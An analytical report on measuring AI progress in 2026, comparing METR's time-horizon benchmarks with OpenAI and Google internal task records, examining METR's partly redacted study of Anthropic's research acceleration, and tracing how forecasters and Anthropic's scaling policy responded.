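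The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR then calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labor, or 16 hours of work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. It stressed that this figure is very uncertain.

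The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. People would achieve a gain of about 1.3% for $3,300, or roughly 21 hours of work, so the best agent matched people on projects up to about that size. The contest's maintainer found many of the AI's ideas unoriginal but thought that about 70% could in principle be added to the project.

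Twenty-one hours of expert work is much longer than 16 minutes, but the two figures measure different things. An agent with a large budget can try many ideas, time each one, and keep whichever works. The contrast suggests that open-endedness alone doesn't explain poor results on real work. Missing context and the lack of a quick, trustworthy check probably matter more.

### Trials with programmers

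Another approach is to measure whether people finish their own work faster with AI. In a randomized trial, the tasks for which a person may use AI are chosen at random, so that easy tasks don't all end up on one side of the comparison. METR ran such a trial in 2025. According to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's research, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down by 19%. If that means their tasks took 19% longer, the uplift (speed with AI divided by speed without it) was about 0.84.

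Models of the same period succeeded almost every time on METR's test tasks that take people up to four minutes. The two results are compatible because an agent can solve short problems without saving time for someone who already knows the code and has to explain the task, wait for the answer and check it.

In its 2026 follow-up, METR estimated an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. This is probably too low because AI enthusiasts were reluctant to take part, and this problem gets worse as AI improves. METR mentioned other methods in its February 2026 progress report, such as automated analysis of coding agents' records.

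A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation produced a higher figure. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that implies an uplift of at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The question is hypothetical, and people who use a tool all day may overrate it. Still, respondents placed this value on agents that, as the next figures show, fail at most tasks longer than two hours.

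### Task records from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published the most detailed data on real work. For its September 2026 report, it used an AI classifier to review requests that staff had made to coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. It counted everyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who maintain infrastructure.

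Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could, "under human direction", carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention rate gives some indication of how much direction that can involve.

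According to OpenAI's November report, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The kind of work made at least as much difference as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. TechRadar gives average success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the lowest rates, 29% for building environments for training and testing models and 25% for the code that runs finished models.

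Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success by task length with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show how fast Google's agents are improving.

### Naam's comparison

From these charts, Naam derives 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He then converts the companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons, using the rule that the horizon doubles every five points. This gives 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as their real horizons. Naam says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

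His second claim matters more for forecasting: OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew so slowly between June and October 2026 that the gap is widening.

The gap between benchmark results and real research work is not in dispute. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI itself reported worse results on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. People disagree about how large the gap is and whether it is growing.

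### Impossible tasks and the growth rate

OpenAI's published success rates are enough for a rough independent check. Tasks of two to four hours count here as 2.8 hours, and those of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints). With METR's S-shaped curve drawn through the two success rates for each month, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, a pace that would double it every 19 months.

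The two growth rates differ because the curve became flatter. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, where they had mostly failed, and the curve implies that they improved little on short ones. This calculation extends the curve far below two hours, so the 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% ones. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he first adjusted OpenAI's success rates upwards.

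He made that adjustment because researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or unsolvable task, or one of the agent's tools breaks. These problems lower the 80% horizon in particular. If a tenth of all tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 90%, and an agent must complete 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall.

The next table shows the same calculation for only the possible tasks, assuming that the share of impossible tasks is the same at every task length and in both months.

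| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 min to 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 min | 19 months |
| 10% | 1 h to 3 h | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 min | 9 months |
| 20% | 1 h 12 min to 4 h 8 min | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 min | 6 months |

The 50% horizon doubles every four to five months in every row, close to METR's pace for models since 2023. The growth of the 80% horizon depends almost entirely on a quantity that nobody has measured well. Naam reports that different assumptions about these failures don't change his overall conclusions much. That seems right for the level of the 80% horizon, since even 44 minutes is a small fraction of 8.8 hours, but his conclusion about growth looks less secure.

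The claim that the gap has widened still has some support. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. At that rate, the five-point rule implies that the 80% horizon should have grown by a factor of about 3.8 between March and October, but in the table it grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3. The gap at 80% therefore widened under each of these assumptions, though much less if a fifth of tasks are impossible than if none are.

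OpenAI excludes uncertain outcomes, so its reported success rates are too high if hidden mistakes are common among them. The estimated task lengths are also noisy. When a task estimated at three hours really takes one hour or ten, the measured curve is flatter than the true one, which lowers the measured 80% horizon even though the agent performs no worse.

### Whose hours, which tasks and which models

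Part of the gap may come from measuring task length differently. METR uses the time capable newcomers need. If OpenAI uses the time its own researchers need, the same piece of work counts as much shorter in its data. Naam acknowledges that experts can be up to ten times as fast but notes that his gaps are larger. Dividing the gaps of 33 and 41 by METR's range of 5 to 18 leaves factors of roughly 2 to 8, or one to three doublings.

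It is unclear whether to divide by the ratio between experts and newcomers at all, because OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take. If the classifier estimated the time for a typical programmer, the whole gap remains. A constant ratio also can't explain why the gap would grow.

A change in the tasks could explain that. OpenAI found that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer, higher-level work. When people hand over harder tasks as agents improve, success rates rise more slowly than ability does. Suppose half of an agent's tasks involve monitoring, where it succeeds 79% of the time, and half involve code for running finished models, where it succeeds 25% of the time, for an average of 52%. If monitoring shrinks to a quarter of the tasks, the average drops to 38.5% even though the agent hasn't changed.

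But the mix at OpenAI may have shifted toward easier tasks. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, their use had grown notably in monitoring and technical help, where their success rates were 79% and 72%, according to the November report. Researchers may also have learned which requests the agents can't handle and stopped making them. Both changes would make the agents' progress look faster than it was, so the changing mix does not necessarily bias the results against AI.

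An index score describes a particular model, but staff may sometimes use a weaker one. In August, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to higher-security research environments, which may have kept it out of some everyday work during the months that Naam compares. The five-point rule is also untested beyond 80% horizons of about four hours, and Naam's gaps shrink to 15 and 27 when measured against four hours.

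His window, June to October, is also short. With a doubling every four months, it covers only one doubling, and METR's intervals for a single model have often been wider than that.

The gap may well widen, too. *How to game the METR plot* warned about training aimed at METR's kinds of tasks. Such training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers would raise test scores faster than performance on the rest of a researcher's job.

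### Replies from METR and the forecasters

METR and the AI Futures Project had accepted part of the criticism before Naam made it. METR had published its comparison of contractors and maintainers, and Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* said benchmark times and real times might differ significantly. Kokotajlo sets the requirement for an Automated Coder as high as an 80% horizon of one working year partly because an hour of work on METR's scale is easier than an hour of real work. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, one working year on METR's scale is about 61 hours of real work.

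If a forecaster already allowed for the gap between benchmarks and real work when choosing the requirement in METR hours, the complaint about level is answered, and subtracting the gap again would count it twice. The complaint about growth remains, because a requirement in METR hours only works if the ratio of METR hours to real hours stays the same.

The AI Futures Project's revision of 10 November followed METR's study of Anthropic. It wasn't a response to Naam's article, which appeared on the 20th. Rodriguez notes that the speed-up METR estimated in the study applies to tasks that people can easily measure.

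Naam's case almost entirely leaves out Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable task data. Parts of METR's study are redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether agents at Anthropic also do much worse on real tasks than on tests.

### A delay or a slower trend

There is strong evidence that AI does worse outside METR's software tasks than the headline time horizons suggest. Two companies' records, trials with programmers and results for visual computer use all show this gap. If horizons double every four months, a forecaster who ignores a constant 33-fold gap will predict a capability about 20 months too early. If most of the gap comes from differences in the kinds of hours being measured, the prediction will be three months to a year too early.

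The evidence for slower growth is weaker and depends on how reliable a plan needs the AI to be. At 50% success, growth on OpenAI's real tasks was roughly as fast as on METR's tests. At 80%, growth was probably slower between March and October, but the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 19 months.

That range shifts the forecast by about a decade. Going from 16 minutes to 61 hours takes 7.8 doublings. Starting from October 2026, these would be complete in May 2029 if each took four months, and in 2038 or 2039 if each took 19 months. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, the starting point is 44 minutes and the doubling time is six months, which puts the date in early 2030. A planner who needs agents to work unsupervised should take the slower possibilities seriously. The 50% figures are more relevant to a planner who only needs agents to speed up the work of people who check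 the results, and those figures give little reason to expect a slowdown.

OpenAI could narrow the range without a new benchmark by setting aside a few hundred real tasks, having its own researchers time a sample and remove the impossible ones, and running each new model on the same set. The mix of tasks would then stay constant, and the time estimates would all refer to OpenAI's own researchers. The set would need many tasks that take less than an hour, because those determine the 80% horizon. After a year, that horizon would be eight times as long with a four-month doubling time and about 1.5 times as long with a 19-month doubling time, a difference large enough to detect even with METR's usual margins of error.

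## The November 2026 study of Anthropic's research speed and the forecasts it changed

On 5 November 2026, METR published its study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models and how much AI contributes to that speed. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group said the study was the biggest single reason for the change.

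Time horizons had little to do with the change in forecasts. METR's study used data from inside a single company, Anthropic, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Forecasters could therefore only partly check the findings that led them to move their dates a long way.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon end it.

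*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the data METR received, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, the efficiency of training methods, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers met its team often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR could hardly have done the study without that help, but it learned how to interpret the data partly from the people whose work it was assessing.

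Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. Midway through the study, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on the split.

The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether the findings depended on the removed material. The findings did depend on it.

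### The index behind the headline figure

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forum user dprkay estimates that the index has risen at 29 points a year since October 2025 (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). METR found this to be 1.9 times the earlier pace, which was therefore about 15 points a year.

METR and Anthropic have published several versions of the ratio:

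| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, as published with the model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| AECI, range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

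The 1.4 figure does not fit the headline well. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, which did not settle on either. Anthropic may have understated its models' earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

An understatement matters a lot because the scores from around October 2025 end one line and start the other. The index rose about 24 points in the 19 months from March 2024 and 29 points in the following year. If the models of October 2025 deserved three more points than they got, the earlier gain would be 27 points and the later one 26, and the ratio of the new pace to the old would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. This rough calculation uses only the end points, whereas METR fitted lines to all the models, but the ratio would fall with either method.

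The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of its summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year, a pace of 29 is only 1.45 times as fast. Anyone who quotes the factor of two should also state the baseline pace.

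Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less certain. Because the index uses an S-shaped curve, a rise from 95% to 97% on a benchmark counts more than six times as much as a rise from 50% to 52%, so a few questions can noticeably change a strong model's score. The newest models also have the most influence on the slope since October.

All of this concerns tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. METR also noted that growth in the index has at times understated the growth in what the models achieve in practice.

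### Why reports of twelvefold productivity say little

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they were without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

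People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, AI increased the time developers took by 19%, but the 16 participants believed afterwards that it had reduced their time by 20%, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. When METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May 2026, it cited this kind of error, the small sample and the framing of the questions.

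If employees exaggerated their uplift by a factor of 1.5, it would still be eightfold, so the harder problem is converting uplift into progress. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing computing power, which AI assistance leaves unchanged, and half from better software. In Kwa's formula, twelve times as much effective labour speeds up software progress by a factor of 12^α. If α is 0.2, software improves 1.6 times as fast and overall progress is 1.3 times as fast. If α is 0.35, the figures are 2.4 and 1.7. So even if every employee had answered accurately, the polls would be consistent with almost any acceleration in METR's range.

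### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Nobody can measure this share directly, because there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against. METR therefore had to judge which other causes could explain the data. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

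In interviews, researchers said that AI mainly helps people do research and contributes little on its own. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

METR and the economists Imas and Garicano, who credit much of the acceleration to spending and other inputs, disagree partly about how to count Anthropic's increased spending on running AI agents. An economist can count the money as an input, while METR counts the agents' work as AI assistance. But a forecast depends on why the agents are helping more. If it is only because the company runs more of them, progress slows when the budget stops growing, but if each generation of agents is better than the last, progress could keep speeding up on a constant budget.

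*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum page of short posts begun in 2024, offers an explanation of Anthropic's speedup that doesn't involve AI assistance. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when developers introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's scores also began rising about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Each company's scores sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from the new training later than OpenAI did.

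METR's compute data are evidence against the simplest version of this argument, that Anthropic caught up by putting far more computing power into reinforcement learning. That should have made its training compute grow faster, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This objection would not apply if Anthropic had caught up by using better training methods with the same computing power.

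The shape of the trend gives nostalgebraist some support. Both companies' scores rose in a roughly straight line after their breaks, as one would expect from a one-off improvement in training. METR says AI's contribution at Anthropic grew over time. If AI's share of the speed-up rose from, say, a third to 80% while the total stayed at 1.9, the contribution of everything else must have shrunk by about 70%. That could happen, since one-off gains run out, but it would be a convenient coincidence. METR did see hints that some growth rates had recently increased again, which would fit its account better.

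### What the unreleased models add

The case for a lasting acceleration, rather than a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, relies on three unreleased models that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Adding unreleased models raised the ratio from 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways to see how much depended on which models it showed. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share their dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the current pace. Model 4 stands out more, and dprkay suspects that it belongs to Anthropic's larger Mythos family. In that case, part of its lead comes from its size.

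A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the points quite well. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone. The fairest summary of the public chart seems to be that some acceleration is likely, but a doubling of the underlying pace is harder to see without METR's line through the points.

The comparison also requires the same dating rule for every model. If an analyst dated older models by their release and the newest models by the end of their training, the newest would appear too early and the line would be too steep. Dating the newest models two months later would spread the last 29 points over 14 months and reduce the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6.

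### From an acceleration of 1.7 to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues first estimated how much of the speedup was due to AI. If Anthropic improves 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI adds 0.72, making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI reaches that level five months later.

The group stresses that this is much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, as the calculation with Kwa's formula illustrates.

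The figure was unlikely under the AI Futures Model. In August, even the model's most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The forecasters kept the simulation and its ranges of inputs but discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, only three months away.

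They also tried methods that ignore further acceleration from automation:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulation, only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AI research taste, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
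| Staff reports of labour uplift | mid-2028 |

A separate toy model by Tom Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the feedback. That would also put the earlier milestone in 2027.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks from the number of rows, because most of the methods rest on recent data from Anthropic and two rely at least partly on self-reports. The research-taste method extrapolates a quantity that nobody has learned to measure well. It does have one advantage for a sceptic, because it depends only on the faster pace and not on what caused it.

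The February date deserves the most doubt. In the median surviving run, AI already matched a median human researcher's taste in September 2026. This fits poorly with METR's finding that AI can't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training. Discarding runs also assumes that the simulation's structure is right and only the inputs were off. If the structure is wrong, the surviving runs may be the ones whose errors happen to produce 1.7. The group looked for such mistakes but reached no strong conclusions.

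The result also depends on how recently the acceleration began. When the forecasters additionally required AI to have sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the simulation's date moved later, because most of the surviving runs had been growing even faster than that. A simple calculation shows how sensitive the forecast is. Take the extra pace due to AI (0.7 in November 2026) and let it keep growing at the rate implied by its value in May:

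| AI-driven acceleration in May 2026 | Progress from November 2026 to November 2027, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.6 |
| 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 1.7 (no further growth) | 1.7 |

All four rows use the same level, the one METR estimated. They differ only in the value six months earlier, when AI contributed less and the effect was harder to detect. METR's index has too few models to determine that earlier value, and the data on research efficiency that might help are among those Anthropic removed.

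In their final forecasts, the group's members settled on 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher and did not adopt the February date. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They admitted that they had hurried and that the post might contain modelling errors.

### How other forecasters responded

Cotra (2026) made almost as strong a claim in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

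She also thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which the company had said it "may imminently meet". The threshold requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on how the threshold is interpreted. METR's central estimate is that total progress is about twice its earlier rate, but the speedup due to AI is only 1.7 times. METR also compared the present with a period that may have been slow, while the policy uses the fastest earlier rate.

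Mowshowitz was far less surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he reports making only minor changes to his views, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He was surprised that so many well-informed people had expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. METR had reasoned, plausibly, that further gains get harder to find and depend on growing computing power, so a marked acceleration would need some other input to grow greatly.

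His lack of surprise fits his view that the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates too far. Someone who already believed in a 1.5x speed-up learns little from an estimate of 1.9x, and has reason to be wary when others change their dates by more than a year because of it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. His agreement adds little independent support because he and METR looked at the same data.

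### What the redactions hide

Outsiders can check part of the case. Epoch AI's index covers Anthropic's public models, and nostalgebraist used it to find the late-2025 break without internal data. Outsiders can also refit METR's chart, as dprkay did. They can't check the scores of the unreleased models, the estimates of progress in training methods, or the details of possible bottlenecks, and they can't see Anthropic's forecasts for its next models. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about this several times as new information came in.

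McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster. The argument is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to the evidence forecasters most want. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks, which won't help forecasters much if it leaves out the same material.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to combine it. Most of the METR staff on the project favoured a figure of about two, and the team disagreed internally. The redacted evidence is therefore probably useful but inconclusive.

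Comparing public and private documents has already revealed a difference in Anthropic's stated confidence. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without METR's access, the public would have had only the more confident wording.

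METR depends on that access. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A company in that position may benefit from looking fast, but Anthropic's safety threshold gives it a reason to report less than a doubling. It isn't obvious which incentive is stronger.

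### How far to discount the update

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 already allows for METR's doubts about how to interpret the data, so a planner who widens it for the same doubts counts them twice. The range doesn't cover the chance that METR misread the evidence in a way an outside reader would have caught, or that Anthropic's selection of data misled METR.

In Kokotajlo's simulation, a speed-up of at least 1.7 had a prior chance of 4%, or odds of 1 to 24. METR's findings would raise that chance to 50% only if they were 24 times as probable with a speed-up that large as with a smaller one. If they are six times as probable, say 60% against 10%, which seems generous for a judgment with so wide a range, the chance rises to 20%. Discarding every run with a smaller speed-up treats the chance as 100%.

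The 4% starting probability is doubtful, because it came from a simulation that its makers never fully trusted and that gave little weight to Anthropic's own estimates. A forecaster who started with a 25% probability that the speed-up was real would end at 67% on the same evidence. Suppose that forecaster sees a 70% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if the speed-up is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their overall forecast would be 53%, compared with 30% for someone who started at 4%.

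These numbers are illustrative, and a speed-up of 1.5 would also bring the dates forward. The two forecasters read the same study and trust METR equally, but they end up 23 percentage points apart because they held different views before 5 November. Discounting for the redactions narrows that gap only to 19 points. If outsiders can rely on the findings only half as much, so that the findings are three times as probable instead of six, the forecasts become 45% and 26%, compared with about 33% and 22% before the study.

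## What funders, developers and governments do with the results

The AI Futures Project had new forecast dates five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. It is much harder to show that a measurement changed what any funder, developer or government did. People in all three groups quote METR's figures, but they can do so without committing to any action.

Evidence that an evaluation result influenced someone comes in three grades. The weakest is a citation, where someone mentions the result while explaining a position. A stronger grade is a revision, where someone changes a stated forecast, or their judgment of whether AI has reached a threshold, and gives the result as the reason. The strongest is a reallocation, where someone moves money, staff or a schedule because of the result. It is usually hard to show that the result caused the move. If a company gets a worrying measurement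 and delays a model a month later, it might have planned the delay anyway.

Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) cites an evaluation result in a typical way. It follows METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic with advice from Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at the policy research organisation RAND, that now is the time to prepare. She could give the same advice if the speed-up were 1.3 instead of 2. The AI Futures Project did revise its forecasts in April and November 2026, and Rodriguez says METR's study changed other experts' minds too. But most people who revise forecasts don't control budgets.

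### Funders and the price of measuring

The clearest effect of the time-horizon trend on spending is at METR, although METR also produced the results. It explained in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it was building longer tasks because leading models could already complete many of the original ones.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR assessed whether that model or near-future models might pose a catastrophic risk. METR says this work inspired it to start assessing risk across the whole industry, using extrapolation as part of the evidence.

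METR told donors that each of its three main programmes could use about $5 million in 2026, but this doesn't show what any donor decided.

The sum also looks small compared with the cost of timing people on long tasks. If four people each spend a month on one task, they work 668 hours in total. At about $156 an hour, based on METR's estimate for expert work on the NanoGPT speedrun, timing one such task would cost roughly $104,000. At that rate, $5 million would pay for 48 tasks if every attempt succeeded, or 24 if half failed, as happened with METR's original longer tasks. Ordinary contractors would cost less, but this calculation leaves no money for writing the tasks or running the models. Doubling a task's length also doubles the cost of timing it, so if the horizon doubles every four months, each new task at the edge of models' ability will cost eight times as much to time after a year.

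AI companies cover some of METR's other costs in kind. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the companies give METR model access and tokens, the units they bill by, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR therefore relies on the companies it evaluates for some of its general work.

The chart's influence on large funders of AI safety work, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Longview Philanthropy, is harder to establish. A grantmaker's remark that timelines are short would show at most that the grantmaker was citing the chart, not that it had changed a funding decision. Better evidence would be a funder giving a doubling time as its reason for preferring one-year projects to five-year ones, or moving a deadline after a new result. Until such evidence turns up, the earlier example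 of a foundation switching between a long and a short project based on a forecast remains hypothetical.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic formally uses the measured speed of progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to what the company's models can do and includes a threshold for automated AI research.

The threshold is older than METR's chart. The October 2024 version, which the forum post *anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy* reproduces, gave two ways to reach it. One was AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The other was a year in which the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. If the average was tenfold growth a year, for example, effective compute would have to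 grow a hundredfold in one year.

A later version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers told Anthropic that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, the company clarified that it meant the rate of capability improvement.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the current definition. One way to meet the threshold is still a single model, which would now have to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The alternative is a doubled pace of progress, on these conditions:

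- The pace is twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

METR's time horizons show why the condition about causes matters. If the baseline is a doubling every seven months, two years of progress in one year means a doubling every three and a half months, which is about the rate since 2024. But the models of early 2024 were too weak for AI assistance to have caused the speed-up. Without the condition, progress measured by time horizons would have crossed the threshold long before AI did any serious research.

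The baseline, meaning the fastest extended progress without AI's help, matters just as much. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025. If the pace of 2025 therefore counts as the baseline, horizons would have to double about every two months to meet the condition. An outsider who measured the slope perfectly still couldn't say whether Anthropic had reached its threshold, because the answer also depends on the baseline and the cause, and nobody can measure the cause directly.

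Anthropic's position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public:

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Early indicators suggest an acceleration of less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Share prospectus | The company may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it has missed an acceleration before |
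| 9 November | Documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model doesn't meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the pace of research across models.

This is the clearest revision by a developer. Anthropic gave its rate of progress as one of two grounds for the decision, although the other was a forecast. It is less clear whether METR's study contributed. Anthropic changed its wording three days before METR published. It may have known METR's conclusions by then, since METR had finished its work on 29 October and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes how METR gave the company the full report to redact. But Anthropic had the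 underlying data all along and could have reached the same conclusion without METR.

The policy lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling because measurements arrive late. As Zinner points out, by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, researchers have already done the work behind those scores. Suppose Anthropic's index normally rises 15 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles. After ten weeks, the best score is only about three points higher than it would have been, and a small error in one model's score could hide that difference.

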